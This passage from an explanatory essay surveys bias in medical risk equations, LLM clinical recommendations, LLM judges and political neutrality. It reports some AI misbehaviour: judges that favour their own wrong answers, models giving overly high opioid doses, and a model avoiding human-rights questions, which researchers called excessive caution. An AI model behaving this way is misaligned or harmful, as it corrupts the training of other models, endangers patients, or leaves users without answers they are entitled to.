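The researchers built one model without race and another that used race and let family history count differently for each racial group. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Black people made up 66.1% of the half of participants it rated most at risk, compared with 74.4% for the model with race. They were 69% of all participants and, judging by the cancer rates in each group, about 72% of those who developed cancer.

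Adding race barely improved how well the models ranked individuals, raising the probability of ranking a person who would develop cancer above one who wouldn't from 60.6% to 61.3%. The main benefit was that predicted risks were closer to the real risks in each group, which matters if a clinic screens everyone above a certain predicted risk. Zink and colleagues also warn that including race can make a model worse if the outcome it is trained to predict is biased. For example, if doctors often fail to diagnose a disease in Black patients, a model that uses race and is trained on diagnoses will underestimate their risk.

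Race stands in for missing information in both the kidney and cancer models, so the best remedy is to collect that information. Until then, the case for using race is stronger in the cancer model, because omitting it would reduce screening for a group with higher rates of the disease. The kidney model's race multiplier, by contrast, could delay treatment for a group with high rates of kidney failure.

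### Old formulas in language models

A language model may keep recommending an old race-based equation after hospitals have replaced it, because it may have learned the equation from thousands of textbooks and web pages. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each. All four gave some answers based on discredited ideas about race. When asked how to calculate GFR, ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race, even though the question didn't mention it. Some answers justified this with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. For lung capacity, the models gave race-based answers only if the question mentioned a Black patient.

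In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more precisely. They asked three models to estimate the GFR of 20,000 simulated patients, then fitted an equation of the same form as CKD-EPI's to the answers. The fitted equation gave each model's implied multiplier for Black patients.

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
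|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4 came close to reproducing the old equation's race adjustment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exaggerated it. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones. GPT-4's estimates were also too high overall, averaging 111.7, while the 2021 equation gave the same simulated patients an average of 92.7. A hospital could avoid both errors by having the language model pass the patient's details to an ordinary calculator, which would also make the choice of equation explicit.

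### The same patient with a different label

Most medical decisions have no equation to look up. Researchers often test how models use group information in these cases by changing only a label such as "Black" or "woman" in a patient description and checking whether the model's answer changes.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical details but different social and demographic backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

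Models recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for patients labelled as low-income. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients. This extra care can harm patients, because an unnecessary procedure can injure them and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can distract doctors from a physical illness.

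The differences did not match what doctors would recommend, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. The comparison with doctors matters because a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. If a test swaps "man" for "woman" for the 60-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2, the estimated GFR should fall from 69 to 52, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong for at least one of them. Swapping the race should change the answer under the 2009 equation but not under the 2021 one. Similarly, a doctor might admit a homeless patient with pneumonia who has nowhere to recover, but send another patient home to rest.

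### How much would the answer have changed anyway?

Language models can also change their answers in response to irrelevant differences in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so most of the changes probably had little to do with gender.

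They then repeated part of an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 comparisons between a change in gender or writing style and a rewording of similar length, only five were statistically significant. All five involved more colourful language, and none involved gender.

Counting changed answers can also miss a real bias. In a test outside medicine, Yang and colleagues asked a model whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female reduced the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40%, but the model was usually so confident that its final answer rarely changed. A similar shift in a medical model would matter most for borderline patients.

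*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in November 2026, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It used six cases of acute pain that Young and Matthews prepared with the help of a language model, and 50 that a clinician wrote. The patients varied by race and sex, which the prompt either stated or implied through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

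The study is good evidence that these models rate pain similarly across races and sexes, because it could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. It is weaker evidence about opioids, because the first part of the study, which used four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The researchers also did not test the most capable models available at the time.

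Equal treatment did not make the models' decisions correct. In all 50 of the clinician's cases, the expert answer was a low dose of an opioid. The models gave the white male patient the high dose in 6% to 93% of their responses, depending on the model and its settings. A label-swapping test would not detect this error in a model that prescribes too much to everyone.

Other recent audits have found small racial differences in some models. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended slightly more invasive dental treatment for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients than for white patients with the same X-ray. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared the accuracy of text-only diagnoses across racial groups and found a few significant differences for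 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none for GPT-5. However, it made 108 such comparisons, and about five would appear significant by chance.

Newer models may be less biased than the ones Omar and colleagues tested, but the choice of labels could also explain some of the contrast. Young and Matthews describe another study of emergency triage (deciding which patients to see first) that compared models' decisions with patients' outcomes. Mentioning homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not, so an audit that varies only race and sex would miss these changes.

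### Checking the answers against patients

A model's answer should sometimes change with a patient's sex or race, so researchers also need evidence of what each patient needed. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young, 2026) tested five models that assigned urgency levels to emergency patients, both by swapping the patient's gender and by comparing the urgency levels with actual hospital admissions. DeepSeek-V3.1's urgency levels tended to shift in favour of one gender when the gender was swapped, yet they matched admissions almost equally well for men and women. A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other, much as measures of fairness conflicted over COMPAS.

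Label-swapping can also reveal patterns in human decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trained a model to imitate a French hospital's recorded triage decisions, then swapped the patients' gender. It found consistent differences in the model's decisions, but cautioned that conclusions about actual care would require a review of patients' charts, data on their outcomes, or new triage decisions by clinicians who did not know the original ones.

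Clinicians' judgements may be biased too. Young and Matthews cite a study of white medical students and junior doctors, half of whom believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than the others did. In another study, men and women in an emergency department reported similar pain, but 67% of the men and 60% of the women received pain relief. A model that matched these decisions perfectly would reproduce the bias. Hospital admission is also partly a clinician's decision, so it is not a neutral measure of how ill someone was. Measured GFR is a better reference, because a doctor's opinion does not affect how fast a patient's kidneys clear a substance from the blood.

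## When is a language model's reliance on prior expectations an error?

When a patient's kidney function has not been measured directly, a formula that uses the patient's sex to estimate it relies on what is typical of other patients. Language models similarly combine evidence with prior expectations when they read a blurred word or answer a question that leaves something out. A good reasoner would sometimes give the same answer, although researchers often describe the result as a cognitive bias.

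### A smudged surname

Suppose a program transcribes 10,000 forms on which the surname is either Martin or Marlin. There are 9,900 Martins and 100 Marlins, so "Martin" is 99 times as likely before the program looks at a form. One kind of smudge on the fourth letter appears on 1% of the Martin forms and 10% of the Marlin forms. The smudge therefore favours "Marlin" by 10 to 1, but "Martin" is still the better answer:

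odds of Martin = 99 × 1/10 = 9.9 to 1

| | Smudged Martins | Smudged Marlins | "Martin" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary archive (9,900 and 100) | 99 | 10 | 99/109 = 91% |
| Balanced test (5,000 of each) | 50 | 500 | 50/550 = 9% |

A program that always reads this smudge as "Martin" is right about 91% of the time in the archive. On a test with equal numbers of both names, it is wrong about 10 times in 11. The test shows what happens when the prior does not fit, but it is a poor guide to how often the program errs in the archive.

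Answering "Martin" on the test would be a reasoning error if the program knew that both names were equally common there. It would also be an error in the archive if the letter were clear enough to favour "Marlin" by 1,000 to 1. Even the best policy for the archive misreads all ten smudged Marlins, much as autocorrect keeps changing the same unusual surnames.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found this pattern in a real archive. They compared traditional text recognisers with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 175 scanned pages from the period of Uruguay's military dictatorship. On the median page, the best vision-language model got 1.7% of characters wrong and the best traditional recogniser 5.7%. But the vision-language models sometimes replaced a word with a plausible alternative, especially names and dates, because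 the surrounding text gives few clues to them. One wrong name barely changes the error rate but matters a great deal in an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses.

The models also corrected spelling mistakes in the documents, although those that accepted a free-form prompt were told to preserve the original spelling. A historian may need the typist's exact spelling, including the mistakes. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), a text-reading model wrongly transcribed a printed "ayreadl" as "already", although that is a good guess at the intended word.

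That error is harder to excuse than the one with the smudged surname because the letters were legible. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases systematically, using clear images of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts with scrambled characters. Character error rates rose by 10.6 to 42.5 percentage points for five vision-language models and by at most 6.1 points for two traditional recognisers. The vision-language models may have been correcting the text to what they expected, or they may have had trouble with unfamiliar sequences. In Greek, one model's fluent but wrong words remained probable even without the image, which suggests guessing, but another's depended heavily on the image.

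One remedy is to give the program a better prior. Speech recognisers have the same trouble with rare names, and *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) compares ways of giving them a list of likely words. An archivist who knew that a file concerned the Marlin family could give the program a similar list, which would add a bias suited to that file.

### Four cards

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad defends models against three charges of cognitive bias. He counts something as a cognitive bias in a model if it would be one in a person. Like Kelly, he takes bias to involve violating a genuine norm, so he can defend a model by arguing either that it met the norm or that the researchers chose the wrong one.

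The first charge concerns "knowledge effects", in which prior knowledge influences reasoning in ways that are not logically justified. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a well-known test of logical reasoning in the 1960s. In Thorstad's version, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Only an ace paired with something other than a two would break the rule, so the logical choice is the ace and the seven. Far fewer than 10% of people choose these cards, and most choose the ace and the two.

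Dasgupta and colleagues gave versions of the task to Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. It did badly by the standard of logic, making the correct choice at most about half the time, and no more than 20% of the time in many versions. It also had a significant tendency to turn the card corresponding to the two.

Thorstad's defence uses a theory of how people reason that Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994. They suggested that people treat the task as a question about probability, and turn over the cards that best help them tell whether the rule holds or the two sides are unrelated. The theory depends on a "rarity assumption" that aces and twos are both fairly uncommon.

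Suppose the cards come from a large pack in which 10% have an ace on the letter side and 20% have a two on the number side, and both hypotheses start out equally likely. The last column shows how much each card reduces the uncertainty on average, out of a possible 1 bit.

| Card turned | Looking for | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if unrelated | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | a two | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
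| Two | an ace | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Seven | an ace | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| King | a two | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

The seven could refute the rule, but it probably has no ace on the back whether or not the rule is true. Turning over the two is almost three times as informative as turning over the seven. On this interpretation, people and Chinchilla choose sensibly. Thorstad adds that Chinchilla's choices moved substantially towards the logical answer after further training that rewarded that answer, so the model could also learn the logical version of the task.

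Thorstad acknowledges that the defence is conditional. He argues only that anyone who accepts the probabilistic standard for people should accept it for models, and offers no new evidence that the standard is right. Someone who thinks most people fail Wason's test can still say that Chinchilla fails it too. The standard also favours turning the two over the seven only if the rarity assumption holds. If 60% of the cards had an ace and 70% had a two, turning the seven would provide about 0.40 bits of information and turning the two only 0.06.

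The choice of cards also does not establish that Chinchilla was weighing probabilities, because a program that picked the cards mentioned in the rule would, too, turn over the ace and the two. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by making aces and twos more common and checking whether the model switched to the seven. Thorstad cites experiments on people that varied the probabilities, but none on Chinchilla.

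### Drugs called "N/A"

Thorstad's second case concerns the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It can mislead people when some examples are more memorable than others. In a classic experiment, people heard the names of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous actors, and later recalled more women than men.

Lin and Ng (2023) looked for a similar bias in GPT-3. They trained it to assign descriptions of drug pairs one of five labels, four for kinds of statement about an interaction and one for no interaction. In the dataset, 85.2% of pairs had no interaction. They then replaced every medical term with "N/A". Since the model knew nothing about a drug called "N/A", they held that an unbiased model would use each label 20% of the time and counted any difference from 20% as availability bias.

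Thorstad replies that someone who knows nothing about a particular drug may still know something about drugs in general. If 85% of known pairs do not interact, then 85% is the best starting estimate of the chance that an unknown pair does not interact. He also points out that the 20% standard depends on how the researchers divided the labels. If they had used one label for all interactions instead of four, an "unbiased" model would have had to answer "no interaction" 50% of the time for the same drugs.

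This objection to the 20% standard is convincing, but the data fit Thorstad's alternative less well than he suggests. A score of 26.3, for instance, means the model answered "no interaction" 46.3% of the time.

| Training examples | Bias score for "no interaction" | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% |

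The tendency jumps to almost 98% after 100 training examples and then falls sharply, ending at 72% after 1,000. Thorstad writes that it grows with the amount of training data, as it should if the model is gradually learning the base rate, but these figures don't show that pattern. He also suggests that the model relied on the base rate too little, if anything. That fits the final figure, which is below the base rate, but the figure after 100 examples is above it, so the model does not seem to be following the base rate closely.

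The sentences may also have contained some evidence. "N/A should not be taken with N/A" is a warning whatever the drugs are, so neither 20% nor 85% would be the right probability for it. The 85% base rate is also specific to the dataset. A pharmacist who asks only about suspicious combinations will see a higher proportion of interactions, so a model that still expected 85% of pairs to be safe would have the wrong prior for that work.

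### Misleading code

The third charge is anchoring, in which an initial value has too much influence on a later judgement. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people spun a wheel and then estimated how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates tended to be too close to the number on the wheel, which had nothing to do with the question.

Jones and Steinhardt (2022) tested two models that write code, Codex and CodeGen, on 164 programming problems. Each problem described what the code should do and gave examples of correct results. Before each problem, the researchers added the function's opening line, up to eight lines of the correct solution, and then some wrong lines, such as an instruction to print a value that the function should return. With this code added, the models solved fewer problems and often copied some or all of the wrong lines.

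Thorstad argues that relying on relevant information is not anchoring bias. House buyers offer more when the asking price is higher, which is reasonable because the price gives information about the house. The misleading code shown to the models resembled the problem and often included part of the right answer, so it was much more relevant than a random number from a spun wheel. The models had also learned mostly from helpful prompts, which gave them no reason to treat a prompt as deliberately misleading.

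This shows that using the code wasn't a mistake in itself, but the models may still have given it too much weight. The prompt also included the description and the examples, which conflicted with the wrong lines. A careful programmer would notice that a function that prints its result fails an example that requires it to return the result. Thorstad accepts that one could accuse the models of over-using the code, but objects that Jones and Steinhardt did not try to prove this. The drop in accuracy is some evidence of over-use, though, since the correct solution was the same with or without the misleading code.

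Whether a model should presume that earlier code is helpful also depends on the task. The presumption suits a model that completes a colleague's half-written function, but not one that repairs faulty programs, because the code it receives will always contain a mistake.

Thorstad does not claim that every alleged bias can be explained away. Other researchers argue that models show base rate neglect, the opposite of Lin and Ng's complaint, and he leaves open whether those researchers are right.

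### When the prior should not matter

In some tasks, the evidence fully determines the answer, so prior expectations should not change it. In a simple shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. If the shift is 13, "fgnl" can only mean "stay". Any other word has a probability of zero given the evidence, however common it is.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was probable text, because their basic training is to predict text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did so. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when the answer was an improbable sequence of words. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably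 because people write "30" more often. In one example from the original paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 incorrectly decoded a message as the saying "We are what we repeatedly do."

A defence in Thorstad's style is possible even here, because the model can make decoding errors although the message itself is certain. If a model gets each letter right 95% of the time, it will decode a 20-letter message perfectly only about 36% of the time. Changing "stqy" to "stay" is then a sensible correction. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found evidence that GPT-4 was combining several such processes. Its success at ciphers depended on how probable the answer was, how common the shift was, and how many steps were needed to decode each letter.

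This explains the behaviour but does not make it reliable. Using prior expectations to correct the decoded text helps with ordinary sentences but corrupts unusual text, such as passwords or names. A model that can run a short program to decode the message doesn't need to guess, and McCoy and colleagues suggest adding such tools.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early example of a model that reasons at length before answering. It did much better than previous models on many of the tasks, especially on unusual versions of them. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first. But its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most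 probable. It also tended to write more before answering when the answer was improbable.

Newer models count letters far better. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered five counting questions 100 times each, with reasoning off and with it set to high. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%, and two Claude models were always right in both settings. The experiment did not compare common answers with rare ones, so it can't show that the old effect has gone. But with reasoning set to high, the models made only 20 mistakes in 3,000 attempts, so any remaining effect on this task would be small in that setting.

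Priors still cause errors in less mechanical problems. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions in which the usual answer is wrong because of an unstated physical constraint. For example, people usually walk to a nearby place, but someone going to a car wash needs to bring the car. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type. They had the relevant knowledge about cars but often did not use it.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on imitations, which sounded like riddles but contained no trick. The models looked for a trick in 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles and 49.7% with imitations. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually adapted, but every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of the imitations. Most questions that sound like riddles are riddles, so this experiment, like the balanced test of surnames, makes an unusual case common. Unlike the surname test,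 it gave the models the evidence they needed to drop their expectation, because the imitations could be solved by reading them carefully.

Reasoning helps less when the expectation is strong. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), models predicted the effects of already-studied policies more accurately when they wrote out their reasoning, but the improvement was much smaller when the real result was counter-intuitive. They were right only 39% of the time about an experiment in which nurseries fined parents for collecting their children late and lateness increased. The reasoning often seemed to start from the intuitive answer, which the later steps then had to overcome.

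An answer that ignores the evidence may come from memorisation rather than a general expectation. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered published puzzles about unfamiliar languages, and three leading models gave some answers that contradicted the altered text. The models may have relied on patterns from widely spoken languages, or they may have memorised the published solutions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

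### Do models prefer their own answers because they are better?

Developers often use language models as judges, to compare answers from other models or to provide a reward during training. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own output over text by other models or people. Under this definition, the model need not recognise the text as its own, and its preference need not be an error, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early measurements for confusing self-preference with error. If a model's answers are always better than those of a much weaker model, it should always prefer its own.

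*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. Eleven open models judged their own solutions against those of seven other models on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second position would not distort the result. To measure whether self-preference was justified, the researchers used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

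When Qwen2.5-72B acted as a judge and voted for its own answer to a mathematics problem, the vote was correct 96.6% of the time. The figure for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 95.2%, and on the other tasks the figures were between about 81% and 89%. When its own answer was wrong and its rival's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they tended to choose their own wrong answer more often than weaker models did.

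Both figures can be high at once, as an example with round numbers close to Qwen's shows. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs.

| | Judge's own answer is correct | Rival's answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 960 | 40 |
| Judge votes for itself | 950 | 34 |

The judge voted for itself 984 times, and 950 of those votes (96.5%) were correct. But it missed 34 of the 40 cases (85%) in which its rival was right. A program that always voted for itself without reading anything would be correct 96% of the time and miss all 40. The 96.5% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well a strong model judges, because it mostly reflects how often the model's own answer was right.

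As with the smudged surname, the prior "my answer is probably right" produces few errors overall for a model that is right in 96% of these pairs. But people often use a judge to find the 4% that the model gets wrong. If they train the same model on the judge's verdicts, they will also reward its remaining mistakes.

The results do not show that the judge favours an answer because the judge wrote it. It may instead work through the problem again, make the same mistake and conclude that its first answer was correct. Comparing its verdicts on its own wrong answer and on an identical one from another model would help distinguish these explanations.

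Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and least often when they were models trained to reason at length. The models trained this way were different versions of the other judges, so their training may account for part of the improvement. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing judges that are good at the task and focusing human checks on the kinds of problem the judge tends to get wrong.

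### Is favouring relevance a fault?

Self-preference is one of many biases that researchers attribute to model judges. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds more of them automatically. A "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer in each pair to appeal to a known bias, such as a preference for length, while keeping its final conclusion the same. When the judge chooses the rewritten answer, it must explain its choice, and the teacher looks for a new bias in the explanation. The system then rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test to appeal to the suspected bias, and adds the bias to its list if the judge's error rate rises at all.

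The system listed between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven open models. They include "relevance bias", "accuracy bias", "clarity bias" and "plausibility bias", which sound like good qualities in a judge. The definitions explain some of these names. For example, "accuracy bias" is a preference for answers that look precise even when they are wrong, which is a fault.

"Relevance bias" has more than one meaning. For one model, it means preferring answers that address the question directly, even if they are harmful, over safer but less relevant ones. Whether that is a fault depends on how the developers want the judge to weigh helpfulness against safety. For another model, it means failing to favour relevance, as when a judge chose advice about cover letters in response to a question about CVs.

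"Plausibility bias" is a preference for believable content even when the user has asked for something fictional, but the same preference would help a judge check facts. One definition of "clarity bias" is a judge's preference for the better explained of two equally correct answers, which seems a reasonable way to break a tie. "Numerical bias" mostly refers to arithmetic mistakes, which need not lean in any direction.

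Some models also have opposite entries. The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, includes preferences for both complex and simple explanations. Each preference could apply in different circumstances, but a judge that errs in both directions may just be inconsistent, which statisticians would call variance rather than bias.

The test makes useful preferences look bad because the teacher rewrites only the wrong answers. Suppose the clearer of two answers is correct 70% of the time in ordinary use. A judge with no other information should then choose the clearer one. But if the teacher makes only the wrong answers clearer, this policy will fail whenever the wrong answer becomes clearer than the correct one. To find out whether the preference is a fault, researchers would also need to rewrite the correct answers and measure how many more the judge then gets right.

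The threshold for listing a bias is also low. Rewriting the answers to appeal to "moral licensing" raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs out of 620. Any rewording might do that, as Yang and colleagues found with medical questions. Appealing to "elaboration bias", a liking for extra detail, raised the error rate to 46.8%, an increase that is much harder to attribute to rewording alone.

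Length may explain much of the larger effects. In a separate check on two models, the rewritten answers raised error rates by about 21 percentage points on average, but by only 2.2 points after Lai and colleagues cut them to roughly the length of the originals. They conclude that length was not the main cause, even though most of the increase disappeared. However, cutting an answer short can also make it less convincing for other reasons.

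The best evidence that some of these preferences are faults comes from training. Lai and colleagues trained two judge models on pairs in which the worse answer had been made more appealing, then tested them on unaltered pairs. The models' error rates fell from 14.3% to 13.3% and from 21.5% to 20.3%, whereas training on the original pairs had raised both. So the judges had been giving some superficial qualities too much weight even in ordinary comparisons. However, while both models made fewer mistakes on reasoning questions, they made more on safety questions, where one model's error rate rose from 13.6% to 20.2%.

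## Should a language model be neutral on contested questions?

Researchers could tell when a model judge favoured the wrong answer because they knew which answer was right. Many political questions have no agreed answer to check against, so people often ask for a neutral model instead. Neutrality may mean treating opposing requests equally, so that the model writes equally good speeches for either side of a debate. It may mean explaining a debate over values without taking a side. Or it may mean giving all claims equal weight, whatever the evidence.

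| | Are humans warming the climate? | Should the state ever execute murderers? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Gives believers and sceptics the same facts | Writes equally good speeches for and against |
| Silence on values | Does not apply, since the question is factual | Sets out the arguments without a verdict |
| Equal weight | Presents "yes" and "no" as equally likely | Presents every argument as equally well supported |

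Giving both sides equal weight on the climate question makes a model less accurate. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 95% probable. A model that puts it at 50% for the sake of balance has an expected squared error of 0.25, about five times the 0.0475 it would have at 95%. No evidence settles how much retribution matters, so a model can give opposing moral views on execution equal space without misreporting anything. But it would be wrong to give equal space to a factual claim in that debate if the evidence clearly refutes it.

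A model can treat users equally without becoming less accurate. It can answer a climate sceptic and a climate campaigner with the same patience and the same facts. If each asks for the best case for their view, the sceptic will get a weaker one because the evidence for it is weaker. Equal treatment would give the two views equal weight only if the model had to make both cases equally strong.

### Can any algorithm be neutral?

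*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) defines a system as neutral only if values external to its aim play no role in how it produces its results. A search engine aims at relevance, so it is not neutral if its owner's profits affect the ranking.

By this definition, no search engine can be neutral. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes an unremarkable storm, while another briefly discusses Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, and the second covers a better-known event. Relevance doesn't determine how to weigh these qualities, so the ranking must also depend on something else. The searcher's purpose may determine the weighting, but not if the searcher is a child who is just curious about hurricanes.

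Choosing at random doesn't guarantee neutrality either. If two Democrats and four Republicans are running for president, a newspaper that can interview only one could give each candidate a one-in-six chance. The Republicans would then have a two-in-three chance of getting the interview. The newspaper could instead give each party an even chance, but then each Democrat would be twice as likely to be interviewed as each Republican.

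Phillips-Brown distinguishes values that override a system's aim from values that supplement it. A search engine that ranks its owner's products above more relevant pages lets profit override relevance, which is avoidable. When relevance doesn't settle which of two pages should rank higher, some other value has to supplement it. If a chatbot's aim is to give accurate and useful answers, presenting a refuted claim as equally likely to be true or false lets another value override that aim. A value used to choose which of several good arguments to mention first only supplements it.

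The impossibility applies to a strict form of neutrality, which excludes every consideration other than relevance. People who demand neutrality usually want something narrower, such as a ranking in which political values play no role. Phillips-Brown calls this "local" neutrality and considers it possible, but it can still leave a political party with a fair complaint. Suppose a search engine favours well-known topics for reasons unrelated to politics, which pushes a little-known party down the rankings. The party can object that another weighting would have been just as relevant. A party whose pages are less relevant on every weighting has no such complaint.

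The same problem could arise when chatbots discuss obscure candidates. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), people were much more likely to want help choosing in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. These voters may have few other sources. A model that favours whatever is best documented could disadvantage a little-known candidate even if its developers had no political motive.

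Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is "a false ideal and a faulty shield". A company accused of favouritism should explain which values affect its results and defend them. This is harder to do for a chatbot than for a search engine, because people use the same chatbot as a reference book, a speechwriter and a debating partner, and each use has a different aim.

### Approximating political neutrality

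*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about politics. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours particular values, such as tolerance. Training data and human feedback add further slants. A model that is balanced on average may still give some one-sided answers.

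These arguments are strongest against the idea that a model could affect all sides equally. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. Equal treatment concerns procedure, so a model can come close to it even if its answers happen to help one side. Fisher and colleagues accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who share the values behind them. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

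| Technique | How it works | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives a related fact instead | The reply may confuse or seem to endorse something |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
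| Uniform neutrality | The model responds consistently to all users and sides | It can't adapt to what a user wants |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | It may reinforce what users already think |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users who know of a bias may still be swayed by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different slants compete | Some may spread misinformation |

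Refusal and avoidance are ways of staying silent, and uniform neutrality is a kind of equal treatment. Reasonable pluralism can turn into giving every view equal weight unless someone decides which views are reasonable, and Rawls deliberately left that term vague. Reflective neutrality meets one standard of symmetry, because everyone hears their own opinions, but fails another, because people who ask the same question get different answers.

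Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models used. Their questions included 48 about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. The researchers regarded this as excessive caution, but someone who considers the content of human rights contested might prefer it. Testing for neutrality therefore requires first deciding which questions are open.

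### Does training for truth make a model lean left?

Fisher and colleagues warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, in which case a developer might have to include worse information to achieve balance. An earlier experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), seems to support this worry. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then examined how the models scored political opinions.

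The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on four collections of truths and falsehoods. One came from Wikipedia, one covered science, one contained questions that tend to draw false answers from models, and one consisted of obvious facts and falsehoods generated by language models. The researchers removed explicitly political examples, which made up about 2% of the question collection and less than 1% of the others. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic.

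Left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

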